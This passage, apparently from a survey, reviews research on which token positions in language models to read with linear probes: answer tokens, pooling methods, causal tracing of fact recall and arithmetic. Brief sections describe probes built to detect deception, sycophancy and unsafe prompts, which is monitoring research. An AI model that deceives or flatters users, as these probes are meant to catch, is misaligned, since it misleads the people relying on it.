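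However, reading from a good position does not enable a probe to detect truth in general. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, the probes rarely did better than the model's own output scores. They transferred mainly between tasks that call for similar skills, such as different kinds of factual recall.

### Where the signal at the answer comes from

A probe at *Hartford* could succeed because the model has compared the answer with the question, or because something about the answer itself suggests an error. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, using 12 models and four question-answering datasets. In their example, the model is asked for the capital of South Carolina, replies "It is Columbia" and then describes the city. The key tokens of the question are *South Carolina* and *capital*.

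For a probe on layer k, they stopped all later tokens from attending to these key tokens in layers 1 to k. They called a case question-anchored if this flipped the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens instead had much less effect.

Two further tests supported the division. When Luo and colleagues removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone, the probe's output shifted substantially in question-anchored cases but hardly changed in the others. They also replaced a question's key tokens with those of another question, so that a correct answer no longer fitted. This flipped the probe's prediction much more often in question-anchored cases than in the others.

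Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to concern better-known people and things. Luo and colleagues conclude that a model relies on the link between question and answer when it has learned the fact, and on patterns in its own answer when it hasn't. The way they sorted cases may explain part of this result. If a probe tends to predict "wrong" when it loses information about the question, its prediction will flip mainly when it first predicted "right". Those answers would be more accurate on average, whatever the model did internally.

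The trends were similar at the token just before the exact answer. The model had not yet written the answer at that point, so a stable prediction there can't depend on the answer's words. It may reflect the wording that leads up to the answer, or the probe may simply make the same prediction with or without the question. This makes it harder to interpret the answer-anchored group as a single mechanism.

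Still, the test with the question removed suggests that the answer contains some evidence of its own, which a probe on the last input token can't use. A single probe on the exact answer token doesn't make full use of both kinds of evidence either. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, such a probe reached an AUROC of 0.78. Luo and colleagues raised this to 0.81 by training a probe for each kind of case and weighting the two by which kind a new case resembled. Adjusting the attention from answer tokens to question tokens raised it to 0.83.

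### Statements that a model only reads

A similar choice arises when a researcher gives a model a finished statement and tests whether its states distinguish true from false. Most studies read the state at the final full stop. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) object that this assumes the full stop carries the whole truth signal. "Boston is in the US." becomes true or false at *US*, and they consider it more reasonable to read the state there than to rely on the model to move the signal to the end.

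They also object to sorting every statement into true or false, because a model may know nothing about the subject. Their three datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each includes statements about invented things, such as the city of Staakess, and they label these statements neither true nor false.

The sAwMIL probe learns from the states of all the tokens in a statement, which it treats as a bag with a single label. To learn what marks a true statement, it assumes that at least one token in each true statement carries the signal and that no token in any other statement does. A linear classifier trained on this assumption scores every token in the true statements. The method then keeps the highest-scoring tokens, but only from the part that determines whether the statement is true, such as *Latvia* in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". A second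 linear classifier learns to separate these tokens from all the others.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat the procedure for false statements and for statements that are neither true nor false, then combine the three classifiers to get a probability for each label. Finally, they use a method called conformal prediction, with a separate set of labelled statements, to decide when the probe should return no label.

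They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters and measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. When sAwMIL always had to give a verdict, it averaged 0.96 on cities, 0.79 on medicines and 0.87 on words with training and testing on the same dataset. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, the averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

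The most useful comparison is with a similar three-way classifier trained only on the last token. It did about as well as sAwMIL when tested on last tokens. Both were then applied to every token in a statement, with the highest score at any token deciding the class. In this test, sAwMIL did better in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset.

This result does not show that the full stop lacks the signal. The last-token classifier was trained only on the states of last tokens, so its misleading scores on other tokens are unsurprising. Its good results on last tokens suggest that the signal usually reaches the end of these short statements, as Poulis and colleagues also found for simple claims about cities. The full stop comes immediately after the country's name, so the model has to carry the signal only a short way.

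The results better support the practical warning that a last-token probe can go wrong when other text follows the claim or the researcher doesn't know where the claim ends. In one example with Llama-3-8B, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad placed a false statement inside a longer prompt that ended with a question mark. A simple true-or-false probe scored the statement 0.39 (false) at the full stop but 0.95 (true) at the question mark. sAwMIL doesn't require researchers to choose one position at test time, but for training they still have to mark which part of each statement determines whether it is true.

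They also tested whether the models use the directions these probes find. They shifted the state just before the decisive words, at *in* for the Riga example, and checked whether the probability of *Latvia* changed more than that of random tokens. The average standardized effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL's truth direction and 0.33 for the comparable last-token classifier's. An older last-token probe, TTPD, reached 0.41 even though it classified statements less well. All three confidence intervals overlap, so training on every token was not clearly better for finding a direction that affects the output.

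### The last token of a name

When a name or word spans several tokens, the researcher also has to decide which of them to read. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "northeastern" into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, none of which means north or east. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) studies how this model and Llama-3-8B turn such pieces into something meaningful.

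Researchers trained linear probes to identify nearby tokens from a hidden state. For example, one probe's task was to identify the previous token, *Star*, from the state at *Wars*. At the last token of a name, accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for the previous tokens and for the token itself. The same drop occurred at the last token of ordinary words with several tokens, but not at tokens elsewhere, including *Star*.

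Feucht and colleagues interpret this erasure as a trace of the model replacing the separate pieces with a representation of the whole name. The erasure is only indirect evidence of this, but the interpretation fits earlier findings that facts about a subject such as the Space Needle gather at the last token of its name. A possible reason is that the model reads the tokens in order, so at *Space* it can't yet know whether the text will continue with *Needle*, *Jam* or *Station*. A distinctive name may be clear sooner, since *The*, *E* and *iff* may be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower.

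Erasure is not a reliable way to find names, though. Feucht and colleagues used it to search 500 Wikipedia articles for groups of tokens that a model treats as units. In Llama-2-7B, 44.9% of the groups they found were multi-token names or words, and they missed most of those in the articles. In Llama-3-8B, which has a larger token vocabulary, the share was only 5%, and the results included longer phrases such as "gold medalists". They tested only these two models, in English and with names the models already knew.

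The finding helps specify which token to read. If an answer takes several tokens, the model may represent the whole answer only at the last one. This is consistent with results from Orgad and colleagues, whose probes did better on the last exact answer token than on the first.

### What the end of the prompt still offers

Researchers who read the last input token can reply that exact answer tokens don't exist until the model has answered. That is too late to decide whether the model should answer at all or look something up first. The strong signal just after the prompt is available before the model answers. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. A probe at that position may be less accurate than one that can draw on the answer, but it can predict errors before the model makes them, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did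 for factual questions.

Finding the exact answer tokens also requires a separate procedure, while the last input token is always in a known place. The procedures work well on short factual answers. Luo and colleagues checked by hand the answer tokens that GPT-4o located and found that it was right 96.6% of the time. But the text search in the original study required the correct answer, which someone using a probe to detect errors would not have. A summary or an essay may also have no single answer to locate. Orgad and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work, but suggest reading the most meaningful names in a summary.

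Another objection is that the token before the answer may show more about the model's reasoning than the exact answer token does. The state at *Hartford* is well suited to judging the answer, but the model produced that word from its state at *is*, which is therefore closer to the computation involved in producing it. If the reply begins with the answer, the token before it is the last input token.

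## The case for combining many tokens

A researcher who reads a single token has to decide in advance where the information will be. That is hard for a long conversation, where the evidence may be one phrase in the middle of a message or may build up over several turns. Some researchers therefore use a probe to score every token and then combine the scores, which they call pooling.

### Five ways to pool

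Suppose a linear probe detects personal names, and a model splits the message "Call Maria after lunch" into four tokens. The probe gives token t the score s_t = w · h_t, where h_t is the token's hidden state at the chosen layer and w is the vector of the probe's learned weights. Let the scores be −2 for *Call*, 6 for *Maria*, −4 for *after* and −4 for *lunch*. The probe reports a name if the combined score is above zero.

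*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares the five methods in the table, where T is the number of tokens. The last column shows each method applied to the example.

| Method | Combined score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | −4 |
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_T) / T | −1 |
| Max | the largest of s_1, …, s_T | 6 |
| Softmax | sum of p_t × s_t, with p_t = exp(s_t / φ) / sum of exp(s_j / φ) over all tokens j | 3.1 |
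| Attention | sum of a_t × s_t, with a_t = exp(u · h_t) / sum of exp(u · h_j) over all tokens j | 3.2 |

Probing only the last token misses the name because the probe doesn't detect it at *lunch*. Averaging the scores across tokens also misses it, because three low scores outweigh the high one at *Maria*, but taking the maximum score detects it.

Softmax pooling is a weighted average that favours high-scoring tokens. The temperature, φ, controls how strongly it favours them. A tiny φ gives almost the max and a huge one almost the mean. With φ = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used, *Maria* gets 68% of the weight in the example. Attention pooling learns a second set of weights, u, which determines how much each token counts regardless of its score. In the example, *Maria* has an assumed weight of 0.7 and each other token has 0.1. If *after* had the 0.7 instead, the result would be −2.8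 and the probe would miss the name.

Longer texts make these differences larger. If *Maria* were one of 100 tokens and the other 99 scored −4, the mean would be −3.9 and the softmax score −3.3, while the max would still be 6. But in a longer text, an irrelevant token is also more likely to score high by accident, and one such token is enough to make the max high. As a compromise, McKenzie and colleagues also tried averaging the scores over every stretch of 40 consecutive tokens and taking the highest average.

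Researchers can also pool the hidden states first and apply the probe to the result. A linear probe gives the same score in either order with mean pooling. The order matters for max pooling, which takes the largest value across tokens in each dimension separately. Two tokens with states (3, 0) and (0, 3) would give (3, 3), which is neither token's state.

### When the evidence is spread out

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, meaning those in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They used about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o for training, then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, doctor-patient conversations, and prompts written to provoke harmful replies.

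Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best and differed only slightly. The attention probe averaged an AUROC of 0.916 across the six datasets. The last token did consistently poorly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on context from the whole conversation. That would also explain why the max, which keeps only one token's score, usually did worse than the top three methods. The max came close to them on the doctor–patient conversations, where a few specific words may be enough to determine the stakes.

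Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, repeated part of this comparison on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained their probes on 3,000 of the same synthetic texts and tested them on one of the same outside datasets, which contains 2,984 conversations between people and an AI assistant. The best mean-pooled probe reached an AUROC of 0.774, and the attention probe reached 0.755. Two last-token probes, trained in different ways, scored 0.687 and 0.686.

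Bajwa and Poesio left out the chat template's tokens, so their "last token" is the final token of the conversation's text. Their result is therefore only indirect evidence against using the last input token. McKenzie and colleagues included template tokens and found the same weakness, so the exclusion probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The ranking reversed when Bajwa and Poesio studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In their data, a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either repeats the error or names Kyrgyzstan. The two replies differ only in their last word, so an average mixes one informative token with many identical ones. After training on topics such as cities and translations, the best last-token probe reached 0.879 on arithmetic claims, and the mean-pooled probes came last. Attention pooling stayed competitive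 because it could learn which tokens to weight. In one reply, it put 38% of its weight on the repeated answer.

For deception probes, the training method mattered more than the pooling method. The best mean-pooled probe scored 0.722 on new data. A last-token probe built from the difference between the average deceptive and average honest states scored 0.696, but one trained as a standard classifier on the same token scored only 0.571. Comparing the mean-pooled probe with only the last-token classifier would have made the last token look much worse than it was.

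### When the evidence is buried

In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether probes could detect a brief signal in a long text. They inserted a passage of personal data into half of a set of documents, each up to 2,048 tokens long, and trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B to tell which documents contained it. A small neural network that received one vector per document classified 72% of 100 test documents correctly, while MultiMax, a probe developed for Google's Gemini models, classified all of them correctly.

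MultiMax passes each token's state through a small network f and then scores it with several learned vectors v_k, ten in this case. For each vector it keeps the highest score anywhere in the text, and it adds up the results:

score = sum over k of the largest v_k · f(h_t) over all tokens t

One passage of personal data can raise these maxima no matter how much other text surrounds it. Zhang and colleagues present the 72% as a limit of last-token probes, but they describe the single vector as an average over all the tokens. So the experiment is better evidence that averaging dilutes a short signal than that the last token misses it.

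Their other experiments did use the last token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3.5-9B on four tasks. Another model wrote the reasoning texts, and Qwen3.5-9B only read them.

| Task | Last token | MultiMax | Learned final vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user contradict the system's instructions? | 80.2 | 92.9 | 90.1 |
| Does a written line of reasoning repeat itself pointlessly? | 89.5 | 87.5 | 91.5 |
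| Does the reasoning explore several hypotheses? | 76.5 | 87.0 | 84.5 |
| Is the prompt unsafe? | 74.1 | 80.5 | 76.2 |

The last-token probe scored 6 to 13 points below MultiMax on three tasks but slightly above it at detecting repetition. These gaps don't measure the effect of token position alone, because the last-token probe used the model's final layer while MultiMax used a middle one, and middle layers often give better probe results.

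The last column shows the method that Zhang and colleagues propose. Some models come with a small extra module that drafts upcoming tokens to speed up writing. The researchers add a vector after the end of the text, train it to collect the relevant details from the text, and read the module's state at that position. This method also found the planted personal data every time, so one position at the end can be enough if attention has been trained to bring the right detail there. An ordinary last token hasn't been trained this way for the probe's task.

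### When the last token holds up

The last token works better on short texts. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) used sentences from company reports and news articles. Three experts had labelled these as relevant or irrelevant to environmental, social and governance topics, with 2,000 sentences per topic. They pooled the states at each layer, trained a linear classifier per layer and combined the classifiers' outputs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of their four models.

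| Topic and model | Last token | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| Environmental, Qwen-3-8B | 95.1 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Environmental, Qwen-3-14B | 94.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| Social, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4 | 91.2 | 92.1 |
| Social, Qwen-3-8B | 90.3 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Social, Qwen-3-14B | 90.5 | 91.7 | 92.0 |

Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the last token is best for environmental sentences and the max is best for social and governance sentences. The environmental conclusion depends on a single top score. The max was slightly ahead in two of these three models, and each figure is uncertain by about a point. On social topics, the max led the last token by 1.5 to 1.9 points in all three models. On governance, the max in Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score, 86.4%, compared with 86.0% for the last token in the same model.

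The last-token probe was also more sensitive than the mean-pooled probe to the wording of the prompt. The researchers tried seven versions of the prompt for governance, from the bare sentence to a question with a full definition. Across these versions, the last-token probe's accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the model, while the mean-pooled probe's varied by only 0.6 to 2.4. This fits the earlier finding by Iyer and colleagues that asking for the emotion in a comment made it easier to find at the last token. A researcher who relies on that token has to word the prompt more carefully.

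Another test used ten-sentence paragraphs built to contain from zero to ten relevant sentences, to check whether a probe's score rose with that number. For environmental topics, the rank correlation was 0.90 to 0.93 for the mean and 0.70 to 0.80 for the last token. An average is well suited to measuring how much of a text concerns a topic.

The last token did even better in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes to separate rhetorical questions from genuine ones in about 5,000 examples from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, using Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. In early layers, a simple probe based on the difference between class averages scored about 0.60 to 0.65 on both the last token and the mean across tokens. In deeper layers, it reached about 0.8 on the last token and generally less on the mean. Probes trained as classifiers scored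 about 0.85 to 0.90 on Twitter and 0.80 to 0.85 on Reddit from the last token. Averaging never improved on these scores, and its results on Reddit varied widely from layer to layer.

Yao and colleagues also averaged the states over the last five or ten tokens and over the question alone. On Twitter, where each question follows an earlier tweet, these averages were sometimes slightly better than the last token in the middle layers. They were generally less stable on Reddit, where the question can come anywhere in a paragraph. This may be partly because tokens can't attend to later text. One Reddit writer asks "Why not?" and then answers the question, a strong sign that it was rhetorical. That answer can inform the state at the end of the paragraph but not the states at "Why not?", which come before it.

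### Finding good positions without labels

A researcher could look for the tokens most likely to hold the information instead of combining them all. The usual way is to train a probe at every candidate position and layer, which takes many labelled examples. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) use the Jacobian lens's word predictions to rank the positions before training any probe.

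They start with a list of words that express the property of interest. For directions of movement in the model GPT-OSS-20B, the list has 446 tokens, including words in other languages and arrows. They apply the lens to each hidden state and add up the probability it gives to the listed tokens. The logarithm of this sum is the state's loudness:

loudness(h) = log(sum of the lens's probabilities for all tokens on the list)

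The loudness is −3.5 if direction words get 3% of the probability and −1.2 if they get 30%. The researchers pick the layer with the highest average loudness, then the loudest tokens at that layer.

Dimofte and colleagues tested the method on two models that moved through simple mazes. At each step, the model wrote out its reasoning and then chose to go up, down, left or right. To label a token, they cut the reasoning off at that token and made the model choose immediately. A probe then had to predict this choice from the token's state, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

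The researchers trained one linear probe on random positions so that loudness would not affect the training. In GPT-OSS-20B, its accuracy was 75.1% at the 20 loudest positions in each piece of reasoning and 65.5% at random ones. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it was 43.2% at the 60 loudest positions and 34.7% at random ones. The advantage remained after the researchers removed all direction words and the two tokens on either side of each, so the method does more than find places where the model has written a word such as *left*.

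The gain over a good fixed rule was smaller. Dimofte and colleagues compared the loudest token in each sentence of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. Linear probes trained and tested on the same kind of position scored 60.6% on the loudest tokens and 58.0% on the punctuation. Small neural networks scored 67.7% and 65.7%. All the positions the researchers tested come after the last input token, in text the model generated.

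Loudness indicates where to apply a probe but can't replace the probe. When the lens itself was used to predict the direction in GPT-OSS-20B, it was right only 26.6% of the time at the chosen layer. The method has also worked for only one kind of information so far. A second test, on the contents of maze squares, was inconclusive because the probes did poorly at every position. Words for directions are easy to list, but other properties, such as whether an argument is sound, may have no obvious word list.

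### What pooling gives up

Learned pooling can overfit its training data more easily than mean pooling. Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe for high stakes scored slightly higher than mean pooling on texts like its training data (0.996 to 0.993), but lower on real conversations. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, mean pooling performed best with small training sets, and attention and softmax needed more examples to overtake it.

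McKenzie and colleagues also found that single words could cause their attention probe to misclassify a message. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but rated it low-stakes when they removed "emergency". In another message, the probe gave *jammer* a high score but put most of its weight on *research* and *purposes*, so it rated the message low-stakes.

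MultiMax had a similar problem in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 69.0% when they applied their probes for unsafe prompts to a different collection of prompts. The last-token probe fell from 74.1% to 69.0%, so MultiMax lost its whole advantage over it. A version of their own method with two learned vectors scored 78.2% on the original collection and 79.0% on the new one. These results are a reason to test any learned method on new kinds of text, but not a reason to prefer the last token, which did no better than MultiMax on the new prompts and worse than mean pooling on the real conversations.

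A more serious objection for studying reasoning is that a pooled score doesn't show where or when a computation took place. Shuffling the four scores in the "Call Maria" example would leave the mean, max and softmax results unchanged. A researcher can identify the token that produced the max, or inspect the weights in attention pooling, but this only shows where the probe found the information. The model may have computed it elsewhere and copied it there.

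Averaging also mixes states from different stages of reading. In "What is the sum of 3 and 4?", an average would combine the seven states before *4*, which can't hold the answer, with two that can. The last input token at least comes from a definite stage, when the model has read the whole question and written nothing.

Intervening on every token doesn't remove this difficulty. Bajwa and Poesio added a mean-pooled direction for high stakes to all the tokens of low-stakes conversations, in five consecutive layers. This moved the model's yes-or-no judgement about the stakes 72% of the way towards its judgement of high-stakes conversations. The direction clearly affected the model's conclusion, but because they changed every position at once, the experiment can't show which positions mattered.

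## Does the last input token gather the whole question?

Hu and colleagues cite three studies for their claim that the last input token gradually takes in the main information of the question. One traced how a model recalls facts, another how models do arithmetic, and the third examined whether hidden states prepare for the next token or for later ones. These studies and later work building on them support a narrower claim, that attention brings the last token mainly the information the model needs for its next prediction, and that some of the work on a question can happen elsewhere.

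### Where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the hidden states that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) depends on when it completes a factual statement. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, the researcher runs the model on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and stores all the hidden states. The researcher then adds random noise to the subject's tokens and runs the model again, which makes *Paris* much less likely. In a final run, the researcher keeps the noise but restores one stored state, and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

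The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Putting back a single state at the subject's last token (*Tower* in the example) restored 8.7 points at layer 15, almost half the loss. Putting back late-layer states at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect. Meng and colleagues call this unsurprising, since the model is about to predict the answer there, but the effect at the subject was a new discovery.

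Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs, but attention mattered more at the prompt's last token. Meng and colleagues then restored a state while holding the MLPs at that position to their values from the noisy run. This removed the effect of restoring states in the lowest layers but preserved most of the effect in higher layers. They hypothesize that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

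*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports similar results for GPT-J. MLPs mattered at the subject's last token and attention at the prompt's last token. Attention also had a strong effect in the earliest layers at the subject's last token, probably because the model was combining the pieces of the name, as in the token erasure that Feucht and colleagues later studied. Holding this attention at its noisy values did not change the tracing results, so it doesn't seem to be decisive for recall.

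This supports part of what Hu and colleagues claim, because the last token does receive what the model needs to name Paris. But recall seems to begin at *Tower*. The state there can't depend on the words "is located in", so what the model recalls there can't be specific to the question. The model has to select the relevant fact later, at the last token or on the way to it.

The layer at which the information moves also varies between prompts. *Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2*, an Alignment Forum post, compares prompts that require GPT-2 XL to recall a fact with prompts that only require it to finish a common phrase. In both cases, attention moves information from early tokens to the last one, but the transfer centres on different layers. At a given layer, the last token may therefore have received the information for one prompt but not yet for another.

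### Where a model works out a sum

Stolfo and colleagues found a different pattern for arithmetic. They patched components between pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers. Let r be the result for the question that supplies the stored value, and r′ the result for the question that receives it. P is a probability without the patch and P* the same probability with it. The indirect effect of a component is:

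IE = ½ × [(P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′)]

Suppose a patch raises the probability of *7* from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of *8* from 0.60 to 0.40. The two terms are 2 and 0.5, so the indirect effect is 1.25.

The large effects at GPT-J's last token were in the attention steps of layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. These effects could mean that the components carry either the numbers or the result.

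To tell these apart, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs that have different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the numbers should still have an effect, while one that carries the result should have little. The MLPs around layer 20 lost most of their effect, but the pattern for attention hardly changed. This suggests that attention brings the numbers to the last token and that the MLPs there compute the result.

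They summarized this with a measure called relative importance:

RI = sum of log(IE + 1) over the late MLPs at the last token / sum of log(IE + 1) over all MLPs at all positions

"Late" means the upper half of the network. The table gives the relative importance in percent. Goat is a version of LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic.

| Task and model | Different results | Same result |
|---|---|---|
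| Two numbers, GPT-J | 40.2 | 4.4 |
| Two numbers written as words, GPT-J | 27.8 | 4.5 |
| Two numbers, Pythia 2.8B | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| Two numbers, LLaMA 7B | 36.1 | 7.5 |
| Two numbers, Goat | 33.5 | 7.4 |
| Three numbers, Pythia 2.8B | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Three numbers, Pythia 2.8B after extra training | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| Retrieving a number from the prompt, GPT-J | 8.7 | – |
| Recalling a fact, GPT-J | 4.2 | – |

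The formula may account for part of the drop in the last column. When r and r′ are the same number, it reduces to (P* − P)² / (2 × P × P*), and squaring shrinks small effects more than large ones. But the squaring doesn't readily explain why the most influential MLPs at the last token also changed, from layers 19 and 20 to layers 14–18.

The retrieval task shows that a numerical answer is not enough to produce the arithmetic pattern. Each prompt lists how many objects Paul has of two kinds, and the model has to give one of those numbers. The MLPs with the largest effects were at the name of the object being counted, and the late MLPs at the last token had a share of only 8.7%. For facts, the main site was in early layers at the subject, as Meng and colleagues also found.

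The last token may hold the answer even when its share is low, because relative importance leaves out attention, which could bring a nearly complete answer to that token. The 4.2% for facts shows that the late MLPs there contribute little, but it doesn't measure how much information the state has about the fact.

Stolfo and colleagues also examined layer 19, where the late MLPs had their largest effect on every task. They ranked the 4,096 numbers in the MLP's output at the last token by their effect on the answer and compared the top 400 across tasks. Sums in numerals and sums in words had 50% of their top 400 in common, while arithmetic and number retrieval shared 22% or 23%. Arithmetic and factual recall shared 9% to 10%, about what chance would produce. So the model seems to do different things at the same token and layer, depending on the task.

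The pattern also depends on whether the model can do the task. On three-number questions, Pythia 2.8B initially had no clear site in the late MLPs at the last token, except in the final layer. The site appeared after extra training, which raised the model's accuracy to about 40%.

### Preparing for the next token or for later ones

A hidden state can also help the model predict later tokens, through attention. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two ways this could happen. With pre-caching, the model learns to compute something because it will help predict a later token, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this also helps with later tokens because much the same information is useful for predicting them.

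The two explanations lead to different predictions about training. Normally, if a model predicts token 50 badly, training adjusts its weights partly to make the states at earlier tokens more useful for that prediction. This could teach the model to pre-cache. Myopic training blocks these adjustments. The model can still attend to earlier states when it predicts token 50, but the error changes the weights only through the computation at the position where it makes that prediction.

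Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. They measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the tokens that come next. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and a model that couldn't use any earlier tokens 5.33. Context therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit.

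Another version shows how much preparing for later tokens worsens a model's prediction of the next one. It received its earlier states from the fully trained ordinary model, so all its own computation could go toward predicting the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Small models seem to do little pre-caching on ordinary text, and it makes their next-token predictions only slightly worse.

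Transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. In an artificial task, the correct output was sometimes the sum of the sines of the previous ten inputs and otherwise the current input. It helps to compute each sine when its input arrives, even though the model doesn't need it yet. The ordinary models did this and had losses below 0.1, while the myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. Pre-caching was also more important in larger Pythia models, across sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although Wu and colleagues only trained existing models further.

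In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. The myopic models still learned parts of speech and other grammatical features about as well as ordinarily trained ones, but pre-caching contributed more to a feature that reflected how far into the story a token was.

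Rofin and colleagues also point out that a model uses the same weights at every position. If it learns a computation that helps predict the next token at some positions, it may run the same computation at others where the result has no immediate use. Finding information in a state therefore doesn't show that the information serves a purpose there.

Neither study tested whether the last input token gathers the whole question, but both suggest what training encourages a state to contain. At the last input token, the model predicts the start of the reply. If states mostly serve the next prediction, training does little to encourage the state at that token to include parts of the question that don't affect how the reply starts.

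### How little exchange a sum requires

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested the claim more directly by removing as much exchange between tokens as they could without spoiling the answer. They mainly used Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers (0 to 31). The prompts were sums such as "3 + 4 + 5 =", and the model had to answer in one token, without writing out its working. They simplified the model in three steps.

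1. They made the tokens wait. After a chosen number of layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over many prompts of the same form that had the same token in that place. The state at *4* became the average over sums with 4 as the second number. It still reflected the number 4 and the fact that the prompt was a sum of three numbers, but no longer anything specific to the first number being 3.
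2. In the remaining layers, they let only the last token attend to the whole prompt. Every other token could attend only to itself and to the special token that opens the text.
3. They shortened the period in which the last token could attend to the others. After that, it could attend only to itself and the opening token.

Faithfulness is the simplified model's accuracy on the questions that the full model answers correctly. It stayed high when the tokens waited through the first 15 layers (0 to 14) but collapsed when they also waited through layer 15. The last token then needed access to the others only in layers 15 and 16. With these restrictions, faithfulness on three-number sums was 0.995.

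The simplified model combines the numbers only at the last token, and it still gets almost every sum right. It cannot add 3 and 4 at the token *4* and then add 5 later, because the restrictions keep the first number from reaching the state at *4*.

To test whether the full model works in the same way, Mamidanna and colleagues also stopped its last token from attending to the others in one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 greatly reduced performance on every type of problem they tested, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. For three-number sums, they could remove 59 of the 64 attention heads in these two layers and still get 98.8% accuracy. In the simplified model, three of the important heads each attended mainly to a different one of the three numbers.

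Logit lens results fit this account. In both the full and the simplified model, the correct answer began to appear reliably among the lens's top three words around layer 24. Information about the numbers therefore seems to arrive in layers 15 and 16, and the answer becomes readable several layers later.

Older models need more transfer between tokens. The best simplified version of GPT-J started this transfer after 9 layers and needed 8 layers for it, and its faithfulness on two-number addition was only 0.647. It's encouraging that Stolfo and colleagues, using a quite different method, found large attention effects at the last token in roughly the same layers.

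How the tokens are processed before they share information also matters. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four alternatives, including one that let each token attend only to itself and the opening token in the early layers. All four had a faithfulness of zero. The researchers attribute this partly to the loss of general information about the task, so the early layers need the context that marks the prompt as a sum, even though they don't need the particular numbers.

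### Where the simple account fails

The same simplified version of Llama-3-8B worked on some other ways of asking for a sum and failed completely on others. The table gives the accuracy of the full model and the faithfulness of the simplified one. A and B stand for the numbers being added.

| Prompt | Full model's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A + B = | 96.2% | 0.854 |
| The sum of A and B is | 100% | 1.000 |
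| What is the sum of A and B? Answer: | 99.9% | 1.000 |
| If you add A to B, you will get | 99.9% | 0.995 |
| A word problem about John's and Jane's cookies | 99.8% | 0.005 |
| A short Python program that prints a + b | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The full model solves all of these easily, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't explain the failures. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs additional components to understand the word problem and the program. In the program, for example, it may have to connect each number with a variable name before it can use the number. Some of that work may happen at tokens in the middle of the prompt, which the simplified version doesn't allow.

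Once a question involves a simple story, the tokens before the last can't all ignore the rest of the question, even when the answer is just the sum of two small numbers. Some information about the numbers must still reach the last token in these prompts, because the full model predicts the answer from there, but it may arrive in other layers or through other tokens.

The evidence has other limits. The experiments used only single-token numbers, whereas Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into digits. On multiplication, faithfulness was 0.710 for Llama-3-8B and 0.503 for Llama-3.1-8B. Studies of the simplest arithmetic probably overstate the last token's role in reasoning generally.

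### When information about a subject arrives

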